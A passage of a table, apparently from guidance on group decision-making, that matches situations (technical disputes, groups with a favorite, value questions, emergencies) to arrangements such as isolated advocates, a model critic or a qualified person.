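| High, with a technical dispute between cases | Only with expert help | Several hours | Isolated advocates and one round of replies | Judgment |
| High, in a group that already has a favorite | Members know different facts | One meeting | A public model critic that also summarizes the discussion | One experiment, on a task with a right answer |
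| High, mostly about values | Very little | Several days | Isolated advocates and two people scoring separately | Judgment |
| High, in an emergency | Any | Minutes | A qualified person or an existing emergency plan | Judgment |
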